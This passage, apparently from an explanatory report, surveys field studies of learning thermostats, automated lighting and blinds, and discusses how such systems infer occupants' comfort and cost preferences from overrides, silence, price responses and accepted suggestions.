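| 20°C | 2 | 15% | 0.5 | 5% | 1.5 |

The software settles on 21°C for Dana and 20°C for Evan because Evan overrides it less often. Raising the penalty for an override would protect him, but it would also keep rooms too warm for people who do like 20°C.

A field study in the March 2026 issue of *Energy and Buildings* tested a system in an academic building in Ottawa that made small changes to the setpoint and learned from how people adjusted the thermostat. BrainBox AI, a building-controls company whose founder co-wrote the study, summarises it in *Comfort speaks in more than one way*. By the company's account, the system saved up to 12.7% of energy in one zone, where people were comfortable with slightly lower winter temperatures, and kept another zone warmer because the people there wanted that.

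The difference between the zones shows that the system responded to people who objected. It is harder to tell whether it served the people who didn't. BrainBox AI describes the method's logic as "If they are comfortable, nothing happens." That is usually true, but the method relies on the reverse, that if nothing happens they are comfortable, and Evan is a counterexample. The company presents the absence of surveys as an advantage because people get tired of them, but without surveys the system can't identify people like Evan, who are uncomfortable but don't object.

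Schneider, another manufacturer, drew the same conclusion when it tested an AI room controller in four Canadian offices and very few people switched the AI off. A company representative told Facilities Dive that this "would tend to indicate that people are not noticing an issue". Three of the four sites were Schneider's own offices, where employees may have been reluctant to switch off their employer's product.

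Simulations avoid the problem because researchers know the occupants' preferences in advance. In *A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning* (2024), software learned from the overrides of simulated office workers and quickly found the preferences of every type of worker it encountered. The researchers could check this because they had written the preferences and the rules for when each simulated worker would press a button, information that nobody has for a real building.

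### Ignoring silence, or asking about it

Software can also ignore the hours when nobody presses a button. For *Development of a Bayesian based adaptive optimisation algorithm for the thermostat settings*, Lin and Kokogiannakis (2020) put 21 devices with "Want Warmer" and "Want Cooler" buttons around an open-plan office in Sydney with about 375 desks and collected presses for 19 months. They offered no button for "comfortable" and sent no reminders, and many people did not know the buttons were there. They used only the presses to calculate the temperature at which a complaint was equally likely to be about heat or cold, and took that as the best setting.

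This avoids treating unaware or reluctant people as satisfied, but it assumes that people who are too hot are as ready to press as people who are too cold. If those who feel cold press at once and those who feel hot take off a jacket instead, the calculated temperature will be too high. Lin and Kokogiannakis also estimated only small gains. Updating the setting as new complaints arrived would reduce dissatisfaction across the whole office by 1.47%, compared with 0.25% for the best fixed setting. Treating parts of the office separately would bring the reduction to about 5% in the best case.

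Asking people directly remains the best check on all these methods. *Effects of Heat Saving Measures on Thermal Comfort in an Office Building* tested several ways of heating a German office less and used occupants' reports to measure comfort. The strategies saved 9–51% of heat compared with conventional control, and none produced a marked drop in reported comfort. So people who stay quiet while a building saves energy may well be content, and in this study their reports supported that conclusion. A thermostat would not have to ask often. After a week without overrides at 74°F, asking once whether people would like it cooler could distinguish Ann from Bill and Carol without using any electricity on a cooling test.

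## Learning how much comfort people will give up to save money

The temperature people like best is not always the one they would pay for. Someone might want a cooler room, then change their mind on learning what the cooling would cost. Software can try to infer this trade-off between comfort and cost from the adjustments people make as energy prices change. It can also let people set the trade-off themselves, as ecobee's slider did in Ontario, or propose a cheaper schedule for the household to approve. Researchers tested all three approaches in homes in 2014 and 2015.

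### Putting a price on discomfort

Shann and Seuken (2013), in *An Active Learning Approach to Home Heating in the Smart Grid*, designed software for homes where the energy price changes through the day. Nobody wants to adjust the heating at every change, so the software has to estimate how cool a house people will accept at each price. Alan (2016), in *People’s Interaction with Future Autonomous Energy Systems in Their Everyday Lives*, gives a simplified version of the model that a team including Shann and Seuken later used in a field study. With slightly different symbols, it is:

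net benefit per hour = *a* − *b*(*T*₀ − *T*)² − *kp*(*T* − outdoor temperature)

*T* is the indoor temperature, *T*₀ is the temperature the person would choose if heating were free, and *a* is what that temperature is worth to them in pence. The second term is discomfort, and *b* measures how much the person minds it. Because the temperature gap is squared, being 2°C too cold is four times as bad as being 1°C too cold. The last term is the heating cost, where *p* is the price of a unit of energy and *k* is how much energy the house needs each hour for every degree it is warmer than outdoors.

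A little more warmth reduces discomfort at a rate of 2*b*(*T*₀ − *T*) per degree and costs *kp* per degree. It is worth heating the house until the two are equal, which gives:

best temperature = *T*₀ − (*k*/2*b*) × *p*

The best temperature therefore falls in a straight line as the price rises. Suppose a woman would choose 21°C if heating were free, *b* is 1p, and her house uses 0.2 units an hour per degree. Her best temperature then falls by 0.1°C for each penny on the price, from 20.5°C at 5p a unit to 17.5°C at 35p. At 35p, one more degree would cost her 7p an hour and reduce her discomfort by only 6p. Someone who minded the cold twice as much would choose 19.25°C at that price.

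The outdoor temperature drops out because each extra degree costs the same on a mild day as on a freezing one. Shann and Seuken's original version includes it by assuming that when it is colder outside, people like a slightly cooler house but mind more if the house is colder than they like. In their simulations, the preferred temperature fell by about 1°C for every 10°C drop outdoors, close to the rate at which Gunay's office workers adapted.

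To draw the line, the software has to learn *T*₀ and the slope, and it can't separate them unless the price varies. A household that keeps its home at 18°C when energy always costs 30p may like 18°C, or may like 21°C and be economising. If the price fell to 10p, the household would stay at 18°C in the first case and go up to 20°C in the second. On a flat tariff, even years of thermostat data couldn't distinguish the two cases.

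Shann and Seuken's software also asks people, at most once a day, what temperature they want at the current price. It decides when to ask by comparing what it could learn now with what it might learn by waiting, since an answer at a familiar price adds little. In 30-day simulations, timing the question to minimise the user's expected losses in comfort and money worked best, ahead of asking at random or when the software was most uncertain. In one simulated week, the software began 2–3°C away from the ideal temperature and quickly closed the gap. But the simulated users followed the formula exactly, apart from random mistakes, so the results could not show whether real people do.

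### A cool bedroom at a cheap hour

Suppose the woman in the example comes home at 5 p.m., when energy costs 30p, and sets 18°C to save money. At 11 p.m. the price has fallen to 10p. She would like 20°C if she were staying up, but she is going to bed and sleeps better in a cool room, so she sets 18°C again.

The software now has two records, 18°C at 30p and 18°C at 10p. The line through them is flat, so the software infers that she likes 18°C and does not care what heating costs. On Saturday morning, when energy costs 10p and she would like 20°C, she gets 18°C. If she had set 16°C at bedtime, the line would have sloped upwards, as if she wanted more heat when it was expensive. A designer could make the software reject upward slopes as absurd, but it still couldn't represent the real reason for her bedtime setting, which was that she was going to sleep.

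More evenings of data would not help much, because energy is usually cheap at night. Alan lists the field study's half-hourly prices, which ranged from 5p to 12p at 3 a.m. and from 15p to 35p at 5 p.m. Software could learn a separate line for bedtime, but people would then have to make adjustments at several prices in each part of the day, and many make too few.

### Thirty households and a £100 budget

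In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) tried the simplified model in 30 UK homes for four weeks in February and March 2015. Prices came from the UK electricity market, changed every half hour, and ranged from 5p to 35p. The researchers gave each household an online budget of £100, deducted the cost of running the boiler each day, and let people keep whatever was left. This gave people a reason to respond to the prices even though their actual energy tariffs stayed the same.

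Ten households got a manual thermostat with four sliders, which set the temperature for each price band. The sliders always formed a straight line, so moving one also moved the others. Another ten got what the researchers called a direct-learning thermostat. It used every press of the plus or minus button to revise its estimate of the person's line, then heated the house to the temperature on that line for the current price. To allow for mistakes, the software limited the effect of any single press, so people sometimes had to press several times to move the setpoint by half a degree (one woman counted four presses).

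The remaining ten got an indirect-learning thermostat. It ran the same software, but when someone chose a temperature, it heated the house to exactly that temperature for an hour before going back to the learned line. All three designs also had a timetable for switching the boiler on and off, and a boost button that turned the heating on for an hour.

The table gives each group's average, followed in brackets by the standard deviation, which shows how much households differed. Alan and colleagues do not explain how they calculated demand response, but a higher figure means a stronger reaction to prices.

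| Design, over four weeks | Setpoint changes on the home page | Setpoint changes on the settings page | Timetable changes | Uses of the boost button | Spent from the £100 budget | Demand response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 36.7 (52.8) | None available | 18.2 (14.8) | 17.5 (14.1) | £55 (£22) | 36% (19%) |
| Direct learning | 13.3 (14.4) | 6.4 (7.4) | 47.8 (51.3) | 7.3 (4.3) | £55 (£33) | 34% (17%) |
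| Indirect learning | 18.5 (22.8) | 2.5 (3) | 21.8 (19.4) | 14.2 (11.3) | £30 (£15) | 47% (24%) |

The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the groups. But with only ten homes per group, the study could detect only a large effect, so the designs may not have worked equally well. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the gap in spending right at the usual threshold for significance. But the houses differed in insulation and other ways that affect a heating bill, so even a real gap in spending might not be due to the software.

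The interviews, with 26 of the households, are more informative. Everyone was happy for a thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, though one man said this depended on being able to override it easily. Most people accepted lower temperatures at higher prices, as the model assumes. Two households chose the same temperature at every price, which the model can also represent as a flat line. In the University of Southampton's account of the study, some people said the house was a little colder than usual but they did not mind because they were saving money.

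Setting the trade-off by hand took some trial and error. One woman with the manual thermostat thought the heating had broken because the house was freezing, then saw that the energy price was 35p and raised her lowest setpoint. Once people had found their limit, they rarely moved the sliders again. Before saving a change, they could also see how it would affect their estimated cost for the next 30 days. This was one of the most popular features, and it let them explore the trade-off without sitting in a cold room.

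One participant found the straight line limiting and wanted to adjust the sliders separately. A household might, for example, accept 19°C at any price below 30p but turn the heating almost off above that. A straight line can't represent these preferences, whether someone sets it by hand or software learns it.

### What people thought the thermostat was learning

Most users understood that the learning thermostat was connecting their chosen temperatures with prices. Some thought it was learning times of day instead. One man expected that if he chose a temperature at a particular hour, the thermostat would repeat it at that hour on other days. None of the people who made this mistake had heard of the Nest, which does work that way.

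The mistake was more common with the indirect design. An antiques dealer using the direct design described the learning more accurately than two computer science PhD students using the indirect one. Alan and colleagues suggest that direct users learned from seeing the software respond at once. The indirect design followed people's instructions more faithfully but was harder to understand, because it set the temperature they had asked for and then, an hour later, switched to one based on the new price. Most indirect users thought it was going back to the previous setting.

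This confusion can spoil the data. Someone who believes the thermostat learns times of day may turn the heat down at 11 p.m. to teach it that bedrooms should be cool at night. The software will instead record that the person wants less heat when energy is cheap.

Two people, both with the direct-learning design, complained about the temperatures the thermostat chose. The antiques dealer came home to a very warm house, guessed that the thermostat had learned to heat it at that price, and told the interviewer, "Hell no. It's too hot!" The other, a teacher, did not want the house so warm at night, although she still liked the idea of keeping it a degree or two cooler when energy was expensive. She also wanted to make more of the decisions herself. Her complaint about warm nights fits the bedtime example, since software that has learned mostly from daytime settings would respond to low prices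 at night by adding heat.

Only these two of the interviewed households raised the problem, but others may have avoided it by using the timetable. People mostly turned the heating off when they went out, and many also turned it off while cooking and on before a shower. The learning software did not account for these changes. The direct-learning group changed their timetables 48 times on average, though the large standard deviation suggests that a few households made most of the changes. One man in this group looked at the price settings once, at the start, and then changed the timetable about once a day. People could therefore tolerate software that accounted only for prices, since they could make other adjustments themselves.

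### The boost button as an exception

The researchers excluded the boost button from the learning so that people could ask for extra heat without changing the thermostat's estimate of what they normally wanted. The button worked much like the exception flagging that Yang and Newman had proposed two years earlier. People used the button on average once every two to four days, often on mornings when the house was unusually cold.

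The button worked partly because nobody had to think about teaching the thermostat. The manual group, whose thermostats did not learn, used it most. They pressed it because they wanted an hour of heat, and the learning groups presumably did too. People are likely to use a button more if it gives them something they want at once than if it only improves next week's schedule.

But the boost button could only add heat. The woman who wanted a cool bedroom had no similar way to request an unusually low temperature, although she could use the timetable to turn the boiler off. Some people also pressed boost for reasons that the software should have learned from. One woman with the indirect-learning thermostat was delighted whenever the price of energy fell to 5p, and boosted the heating to take advantage. This showed how she responded to prices, but the software didn't learn from it because she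 had used the boost button.

### Why copied adjustments can miss the aim of saving

In Alan and colleagues' trial, people could see the price while they chose a temperature. Most thermostats show only the temperature, so people's adjustments are a poor guide to what they would pay for.

Suppose the woman with the 21°C ideal has an ordinary thermostat and does not know that energy currently costs 35p. She sets it to 21°C, as she would if heat were free. Software that copies her adjustments learns to provide 21°C at that hour. At that price, the best temperature by her own standards is 17.5°C. The extra 3.5°C costs her 24.5p an hour and spares her discomfort worth only 12.25p. She could sincerely tell a survey-taker that she wants to save money and still never choose a setting that reflects it.

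The timing of adjustments makes this worse, because people mostly adjust the thermostat when they are at home and uncomfortable, which reveals little about the hours when they are out. A learner that uses only temperatures the owner has chosen, as the Nest did, can't propose a setback the owner has never tried. The Nest owners who hoped for an energy-saving schedule in 2012 ran into this limit.

Mistaken beliefs can also keep people from trying a cheaper setting. Jim, a participant in the trial described next, had kept his air conditioning at about 76°F all day because he grew up hearing that a steady temperature was most efficient. His log would look the same as that of someone who simply liked 76°F.

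A thermostat should not necessarily give priority to what people say about saving. People can easily favour lower bills before anyone mentions the temperature, and the Californian households with Honeywell thermostats wrote frugal schedules that they then overrode. Telling people how a particular saving would affect their comfort, and asking whether they want it, is a better test than either a general statement or a change to the thermostat setting.

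### A cheaper schedule by email

ThermoCoach, a system that researchers in Virginia and Michigan tested in the summer of 2014, did this by email. The team published the energy results in 2015. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) summarises those results and reports three rounds of interviews with 36 households.

All the households were in Virginia, and each got a Nest thermostat. One group programmed it by hand with the automation turned off. A second used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away. The third, of 13 homes, also programmed it by hand, but in August received one email of suggested schedules. The system had used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags for about six weeks to estimate when each home was usually empty. The suggestions kept the household's normal temperatures for when people were home and raised the setting by 4°F or 8°F for when the home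 was usually empty during the day. Some also raised it at night.

The email put the household's current schedule next to three alternatives:

| Option | Predicted energy saving | Predicted effect on comfort |
|---|---|---|
| High Comfort | 5% | Barely any change |
| Energy Saver | 7% | May decrease slightly |
| Super Energy Saver | 10% | Will decrease |

People could switch to one of these with a click, or edit it first on a web page.

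Over the 12-week trial, homes that received suggestions saved 4.7% more energy than homes with manual programming alone, and 12.4% more than homes with Nest's automation. These figures imply that the automated homes used roughly 8% more energy than the manually programmed homes, which had the same thermostat. The trial took place before Nest redesigned Auto-Schedule that November, so the results may not apply to the current software. Each group had about a dozen homes, so the size of these differences is also uncertain.

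The changes people made to their schedules are more convincing than the energy figures. Before the email, 15 of the 36 homes kept a single temperature all day. Six of these received suggestions, and all six added setbacks. None of the other nine did, although they got Nest's monthly energy reports, which showed how long their air conditioning had run. In total, eight of the 13 homes adopted a new schedule based on the suggestions.

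Jim chose High Comfort, which added setbacks of 8°F and 4°F. He said he would not have known what to do on his own and was now more likely to experiment further. A woman called Amy realised that she probably would not notice if the temperature rose from 75°F to 79°F in the middle of the night. Both had learned that they could save energy without giving up as much comfort as they had thought, though neither had changed their mind about how comfortable they wanted to be.

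The email did not persuade everyone. A man called Steven, who also thought that a steady temperature used less energy, picked Super Energy Saver but edited it to keep the temperature between 76°F and 78°F. If the software had treated his edits as a sign that he wanted more comfort, it would have been wrong, because he was still trying to save energy but was wrong about how to do it.

### Why people refused

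The five households that turned down every option, and the four that changed one before using it, had reasons that the system's sensors could not detect. Some already let the temperature rise to 80°F to save energy and found a setback to 88°F extreme. One woman kept rabbits and did not want the house at 87°F while she was out. Another rejected a warmer bedroom because she was already having hot flashes. A household with a fish tank changed the daytime temperature to suit the fish.

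About 70% of the households had pets, and the owners could refuse or edit a suggestion before it affected an animal. Asking in advance still missed some problems. One woman noticed after the change that her fish tank was "looking unhappy". In another home, a man chose the 10% saving and his wife found the house too warm when she returned. Both households revised their schedules.

In the interviews, which are the main evidence about comfort here, people who took a suggestion mostly seemed content with it. But they had volunteered for the study, and most of them wanted to save energy, so other customers might not open the email. The researchers distributed more than 27,000 flyers and door hangers to find participants, and 25 of the 36 households included somebody with a master's degree or a doctorate.

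People's willingness to trade comfort for money also changed during the summer. Amy picked the most comfortable option because an injury was keeping her husband at home. A participant in the manual group lost her job and wanted to use less cooling. In Shann and Seuken's terms, *b* had risen relative to the value of money for Amy's household and fallen for the other participant's. A thermostat that had learned the trade-off in June would have been wrong for both by August, and it could not have detected either change from the weather or the energy price.

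### How the wording of a suggestion affects the answer

An accepted suggestion is better evidence of what people want than silence, but whether they accept depends on how the software presents the choice. High Comfort was the mildest of the three new schedules, and some people took it because it did not seem like a big change. They might have been less willing if it had been the only alternative to their existing schedule.

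In *Reef*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2017) looked at such reactions in more detail by making 15 interface prototypes for an imaginary thermostat that could predict people's comfort from wearable and indoor sensors. Eleven people acted out winter scenarios with the prototypes in a researcher's home, such as watching television in a cold living room or planning the next week's heating. Each session lasted about two hours, so the study can't show how people would feel after a month with such a thermostat.

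One prototype offered modes with names like "energy saving" and "very comfortable", much as ThermoCoach had. Three participants disliked this because it implied that they had to choose between the two. One of them was comfortable in a cool room with a blanket, so the energy-saving mode was also the comfortable one for that person. If such a person picks "very comfortable" because of the name, the software will learn to overheat the house. Showing the actual temperatures would avoid the problem.

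Another prototype suggested a slightly cooler evening after someone had been comfortable for five days. One participant thought it made no sense to change a temperature that was already right, while another thought one cooler day after five comfortable ones was fair. Huang and colleagues suggest that the first kind of person treats comfort as a necessity and the second treats it as closer to a luxury. Neither would have overridden the thermostat during the five days, so the difference could only show in how they responded to the suggestion.

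People also expected different levels of comfort at different times. One person did not mind waking up "a little chilly", and another was happy for the house to be only half heated when he got home, since it would still feel warmer than the street. A single value of *b* for the whole day would not capture these differences. Neither would PreHeat's miss time, which gives every minute the same weight.

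Some prototypes suggested putting on warmer clothes so that the thermostat could use a lower setpoint. Several of Alan and colleagues' participants had done this when prices were high, but some people in the *Reef* study resented the advice. One said that a thermostat could fairly comment on the temperature of the house but not on what they wore. Someone might put on a sweater to save money but refuse a suggestion to do so, and the software would wrongly treat that refusal as unwillingness to be cooler.

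### What suggestions cost in attention

Two of the ThermoCoach participants who did not adopt a schedule said they were too busy. One rarely had half an hour to spare for a thermostat, and the other did not remember getting the email.

If a suggestion takes half an hour to consider and cuts a $150 monthly bill by 5%, it saves $22.50 over a three-month summer, which many people would think worth the trouble. If the thermostat sent one every week and the later ones saved nothing more, the household would spend six and a half hours to save the same amount. ThermoCoach sent a single email in one season, so we can't tell from its trial how soon people would start ignoring repeated suggestions. Shann and Seuken limited their software to one question a day to keep it from being intrusive, but that is still about 30 a month. The thermostats in the British trial instead learned from the changes people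 chose to make.

Software can bother people less if it lets them decide how often they hear from it. Alan also tested Tariff Agent, which could switch a household to the cheapest electricity tariff each day. Users chose whether it only made suggestions, acted semi-autonomously or acted entirely on its own, and they could change this at any time. Ten households used the first version for two weeks, and twelve used a second version for six weeks, which also let them reduce the daily reports. People were willing to delegate the decision if it saved them trouble, although they still wanted to check the results. When the system chose badly, they tended to take responsibility because they had decided how much freedom to give it. People may be less forgiving of a thermostat, since a bad setpoint makes them cold, while a bad tariff costs them only a few pence.

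The *Reef* participants wanted to hear from a thermostat more in some situations than in others. When it proposed lowering the temperature that evening, they preferred to decide for themselves. When they were planning the week ahead, most were happy to let it start an energy-saving schedule without asking, if they trusted its data and could easily change the result. They had the least patience when it had just made a mistake. In one scenario, they were ill and cold, and the thermostat suggested turning the heat down. If they refused, it explained why it might have misjudged them. Almost nobody wanted to read the explanation, because they just wanted the heat turned up. One participant said, "I don't want to debug it."

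People may also approve something without taking in what it involves. Liz, a ThermoCoach participant, accepted a schedule and believed it suited her, but in the final interview she discovered that it included a setback to 83°F. She then remembered seeing 83°F on the thermostat several times and turning it down, without realising that the schedule had set it. In another home, an error kept a Super Energy Saver schedule from ever starting, and the household did not notice for about two months.

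Liz had clicked to accept 83°F, but her overrides showed that she did not find it acceptable. She suggested that the system should have detected the conflict and emailed her a cooler schedule that still saved some energy. Yang and colleagues recommend the same kind of follow-up, which would require people's attention only when their behaviour no longer matched what they had approved.

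## Lights and blinds that adjust themselves

Liz did not discover her 83°F setback until the final interview, but she would have noticed at once if her lights had gone out while she was reading. A house takes an hour or more to warm up or cool down, whereas a lamp changes instantly, and the person in the room can usually correct it with a switch. Lighting software can therefore get a correction within seconds of a mistake. The drawback is that a light going out interrupts whatever the person is doing, while a wrong setpoint makes a room uncomfortable gradually.

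Fast feedback helps only with mistakes that people notice. People easily overlook a lamp that stays on in a sunny room, and their eyes adapt to one that dims slowly.

### A price for every correction

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, turned a former schoolhouse near Boulder into a home that learned to run its own lighting and heating, and lived in it. The Adaptive House had more than 75 sensors, which recorded things like light, sound, temperature and whether doors were open. Mozer wanted the software to learn from the way residents normally used the switches and thermostats, so that they would not have to program anything.

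The lights had to come on slightly early, because waiting for a motion sensor would have left him walking into a dark room. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, used recent sensor readings to predict where he would be in the next two seconds. A second program chose how bright to make each light. It used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error like the one newer systems use for setpoints, to find the brightness with the lowest cost. In simplified form, the cost was:

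cost = price of the electricity used + *m* × number of corrections

A correction was any occasion when Mozer changed a light himself, and *m* converted his annoyance into money. He explored setting *m* either by estimating how much productive time people lose when the house's settings don't match what they want, or by adjusting it over several months according to how much the residents were willing to pay for gas and electricity. Both methods need information from outside the lighting records, because using the switch shows that someone objected but not how strongly.

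The software also deliberately tried settings dimmer than the best one it had found, much as Gunay's office software later let temperatures drift until somebody pressed a button. Suppose that a dimmer setting saves *s* cents if the resident accepts it. If he objects, he turns the light straight back up, so the attempt saves nothing and costs *m* cents. If he objects with probability *p*, dimming is worthwhile when:

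*p* < *s* / (*s* + *m*)

If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and each correction by the resident counts as a cost of 1 cent, running a 100-watt bulb at half power for three hours saves 1.5 cents, so the software should dim it unless the resident objects more than 60% of the time. An LED of similar brightness uses about 15 watts. Halving its power saves only 0.225 cents, which lowers the threshold to about 18%. The same method would therefore set the lights brighter today than in the 1990s, even for a resident with the same tastes.

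Mozer reported results from 24 days, counting only the times when the house was likely to need artificial light. Electricity costs fell fairly steadily. Discomfort costs, which included the cost of wrong predictions about where he was going, went up and down, partly because a programming error had assigned some of them to the wrong cause. After he fixed the error, discomfort costs fell to less than a cent a day. How good that result is depends on the price he had put on a correction and on how readily he objected. A system's designer may be more patient with it than other people would be.

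Mozer also kept somewhat more regular hours to suit the system. He later described being at work in the evening, remembering that the software would already have started heating the house for his return, and feeling that he ought to go home. The software's predictions of his return would then have become more accurate partly because he had become more predictable. People also adapt to automatic lighting in ways that waste energy. If they rely on a sensor to turn the lights off, they may stop using the switch when they leave, and the building can use more electricity than before.

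### The light that goes out on someone sitting still

When an automated system fails to detect someone who is present, a heated home cools slowly, but an office can suddenly go dark. UT Austin's *Zoltan Nagy is Teaching Lights to Think* (2018) describes two weaknesses of ordinary motion sensors: these sudden switch-offs and the delay meant to prevent them.

A longer delay costs little for one office. If a worker leaves a room with a 60-watt light five times a day, waiting 20 minutes each time instead of 5 uses an extra 75 watt-hours. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs 1.5 cents a day, which most people would pay to avoid sitting in the dark. A company with a thousand such offices would pay $15 a day and might prefer the shorter delay.

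Lighting software can often detect this mistake without anyone touching a switch. If the sensor picks up movement a few seconds after the lights go out, somebody was almost certainly there all along, and the software can wait longer in that office next time. Thermostats rarely get such clear evidence, because a person in a slowly cooling house has no reason to move at any particular moment. Lighting software doesn't have this advantage when it fails to notice that someone has left.

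In *LightLearn*, Park, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to fit the lighting to each room and its occupant. They ran the system for eight weeks in five of their own offices at the University of Texas at Austin, which differed in daylight and in how much light their occupants liked. The software learned separate settings for each office. It kept the lights on for less time than motion sensors would have, and UT Austin quotes Park's estimate that adapting to each room saves about 21% more energy.

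The participants said the lighting was slightly better than before. Ratings from five people, for a system developed in their own offices, can't show that other workers would like it. But the result is encouraging because the system reduced the time the lights were on without making these people less satisfied.

### Remembering the last setting

A much simpler form of learning is to keep whatever brightness a person chose last. *Shared control in office lighting systems* (Lashina, 2022) reports a five-month field study of this approach, in which office workers controlled the lights over groups of desks. One version of the system kept the last setting, and another returned to a default every night. When the system kept the last setting, people made fewer adjustments and the lighting matched their individual preferences better.

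Here, fewer adjustments are good evidence of an improvement, because the researchers also examined the lighting itself. With the nightly reset, someone who wanted brighter light had to ask for it again every morning.

Lashina also tested a version of the system that treated the light level a person chose as a target for lamps and daylight together. A woman who sets her lamp to 60% on a dull morning may want the lamp at 60%, or she may want a certain amount of light on her desk, in which case the lamp should dim when the sun comes out. This version assumed the second. The study found no evidence that it was better. People may judge a room by how bright its lamps or walls look, as well as by the light falling on the desk.

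### Blinds that people switched to manual

Blinds are harder to automate than lamps because they change several things at once. Lowering a blind reduces glare and heat, but it also blocks daylight and the view. A person might raise it again just to check the weather, or because they want the heat, daylight or view back.

*Building automation and perceived control* (Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues, 2014) reports a five-month study of 40 Dutch offices with motorised exterior blinds. The blinds moved automatically unless occupants overrode them or switched the automatic mode off. The researchers recorded 3,433 adjustments, an average of 0.86 per office per day, and occupants made 73.6% of them. In most of the offices, the occupants switched the automatic mode off.

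The 73.6% is not an override rate, because it includes adjustments people had to make themselves after switching off the automatic mode, when there was no automatic setting to correct. An office that switched it off on the first day could add five months of manual adjustments to the total. In the offices that kept the automatic mode, people may have overridden it often or hardly at all.

People lowered the blinds more when there was more sunshine, but the correlation was only 0.354, so sunshine accounted for about an eighth of the variation. Meerbeek and colleagues identified four types of user, each with different reasons for moving the blinds. A controller that responded to the sun the same way in every office would have suited some of these people better than others.

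Most of the occupants who turned the automatic mode off left it off for good. In *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption*, Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues fed the recorded patterns into a simulation of the building and found that these patterns significantly affected the energy needed for heating and cooling. An engineer who assumed that the automatic mode stayed on would therefore have misjudged this building's energy savings, much as utilities did with programmable thermostats.

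### A bad result or a loss of control

Fay and Greg, two invented office workers, each raise a blind that has just lowered itself. Fay finds the room too dark. Greg would have been happy with the blind in that position if he had lowered it himself, but he dislikes it moving without his say. Their button presses look the same in a log. Fay needs a better rule for when the blind comes down, but that might not help Greg at all, who may instead need a warning or the chance to refuse.

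We can't tell from the number of people who switch off automatic blinds how many are like Fay and how many are like Greg, because switching off prevents both unwanted positions and unrequested movements. The direction of people's corrections is more informative. In a study by Reinhart and Voss, office workers accepted it when the system raised the blinds, but when it lowered them to keep out the sun, they raised them again 88% of the time. Anyone who objected to automatic movement itself would have had a reason to reverse both movements, so most of these corrections were probably objections to the blinds' new position.

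Another approach is to show people what the automation is doing and what it is about to do. *Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving* (Meerbeek, de Bakker and colleagues, 2016) tested this in two experiments with 72 participants and a virtual window. People who had this information about the blinds were more satisfied and made fewer corrections. The information did not change how much glare came through the window, so some of the corrections people made without it must have had a cause other than glare, such as surprise or uncertainty about what would happen next. The experiments could not show whether people would still look at the display after months in a real office.

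Comparing a manual room with an automatic one is less conclusive. *Our Inherent Desire for Control* describes a study of two prototype offices, one where people controlled the window and shading and one where both were automated. People were more satisfied with the manual room, but they may have opened the window at different times than the software did, so the rooms could have differed in air and light as well as in who made the decisions. The automation also made people more conscious of the conditions around them, so they might have complained about a draught they would have ignored in the manual room.

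Researchers can partly address this problem by measuring the conditions whenever people rate their comfort, then comparing ratings from similar conditions. *Automatic vs manual control strategy for window blinds and ceiling lights* recorded both conditions and ratings in Trondheim, Norway, where 11 people worked in two laboratory offices over 19 days. With so few people, there may be few close matches to compare.

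Lashina found more direct evidence that control matters in itself. In an earlier field study lasting three and a half months, she gave office workers control of their lighting and later took it away. They minded losing it more than they had enjoyed getting it. They had worked without control at the start, so the quality of the uncontrolled lighting is unlikely to explain the whole reaction, although daylight would have changed in the meantime. An employer who replaces switches with automatic lighting may therefore face complaints that the same lighting would not provoke in a new building.

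### Rules that people can read

If some people object mainly to losing control, showing them why the software acts and letting them refuse its actions should help. Cheverst, Byun and colleagues built an office controller on this principle at Lancaster University in England. *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour* (2005) contrasts it with Mozer's house, where the resident could not inspect what the software had learned.

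The controller recorded the temperature, humidity, noise, light, the position of the window, and when the person used a fan or heater. It turned these records into rules of the form "if the room is hot, turn the fan on", each with a confidence level. For each appliance, people could choose whether the software acted automatically or asked first. They could also see the rule behind a suggestion and the records it came from, stop the software from using that rule, or write their own.

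In one example from the paper, the software used ten one-minute records to derive a rule that kept the fan off when the temperature was mild, the room was loud, the humidity and light were normal, and the window was closed. The rule had a confidence of 0.85, but the room was loud in all ten records, so they contained no evidence that noise mattered. Someone reading the rule could spot the unsupported noise condition at once and remove it, while someone who could only watch the fan might take weeks to work out why it behaved differently in a quiet room.

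The only users were four of the system's developers, who tried it in their own offices for about a month and kept modifying it during that time. The trial therefore gives no useful override rate, but it did reveal practical problems with getting input from users. In the first version, users had to record each use of the fan by clicking a box, which they found too much trouble. Another version interrupted them with a message on their main screen that they had to answer. They disliked this so much that Cheverst and colleagues moved the prompts to a separate touchscreen.

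The developers also disagreed about which appliance should need approval before starting. One was happy for the heater to come on automatically but wanted a prompt before the fan started, because it might blow papers around. Another wanted the opposite. Since each accepted automatic action for one appliance, they seem to have been weighing what would happen if the software made a mistake rather than objecting to automatic action in general.

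The team also gave a questionnaire to 30 people, including the four developers. More than 90% wanted to be able to control such a system, 75% wanted it to ask before acting, and only 17% liked the idea of starting it and forgetting about it. Only 10% found a table of if-then rules clear, but 69% found the same kind of information clear when it was written as a sentence, such as one explaining that the fan came on because the room was hot and humid.

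### From one desk to a whole home

The questionnaire also suggests that people are less willing to accept automation at work. More than 60% wanted automatic lights at home, but only 33% wanted them in the office. Over 60% would let a system learn their habits at home, compared with 13% at work. The high switch-off rate in the Dutch offices may therefore overstate how many people would reject automatic blinds at home. However, 26 of the 30 people had never used the controller, and people who like the idea of automatic lights may change their minds after a week with them.

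Homes are also harder than offices because people do more varied things in the same room, and the right brightness depends on the activity. An office worker usually does similar things at the same desk every day, so reusing the last brightness setting works well. In a living room, the last setting of the evening might be a dim light for watching a film, which would be too dark for breakfast the next morning. A motion sensor can't distinguish someone reading on the sofa from someone watching television there. Several people may also use the same switch, and a record of a press does not show who made it.

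An office and a bedroom at night also differ in which occupancy error is worse. In an office, turning a light on for somebody who does not need it wastes a little electricity, while turning it off on somebody at work is a nuisance. In a bedroom at night, turning a light off while its owner is asleep does no harm, but turning it on at 3 a.m. because somebody rolled over will wake them up.

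## Routines and assistants that act on habits

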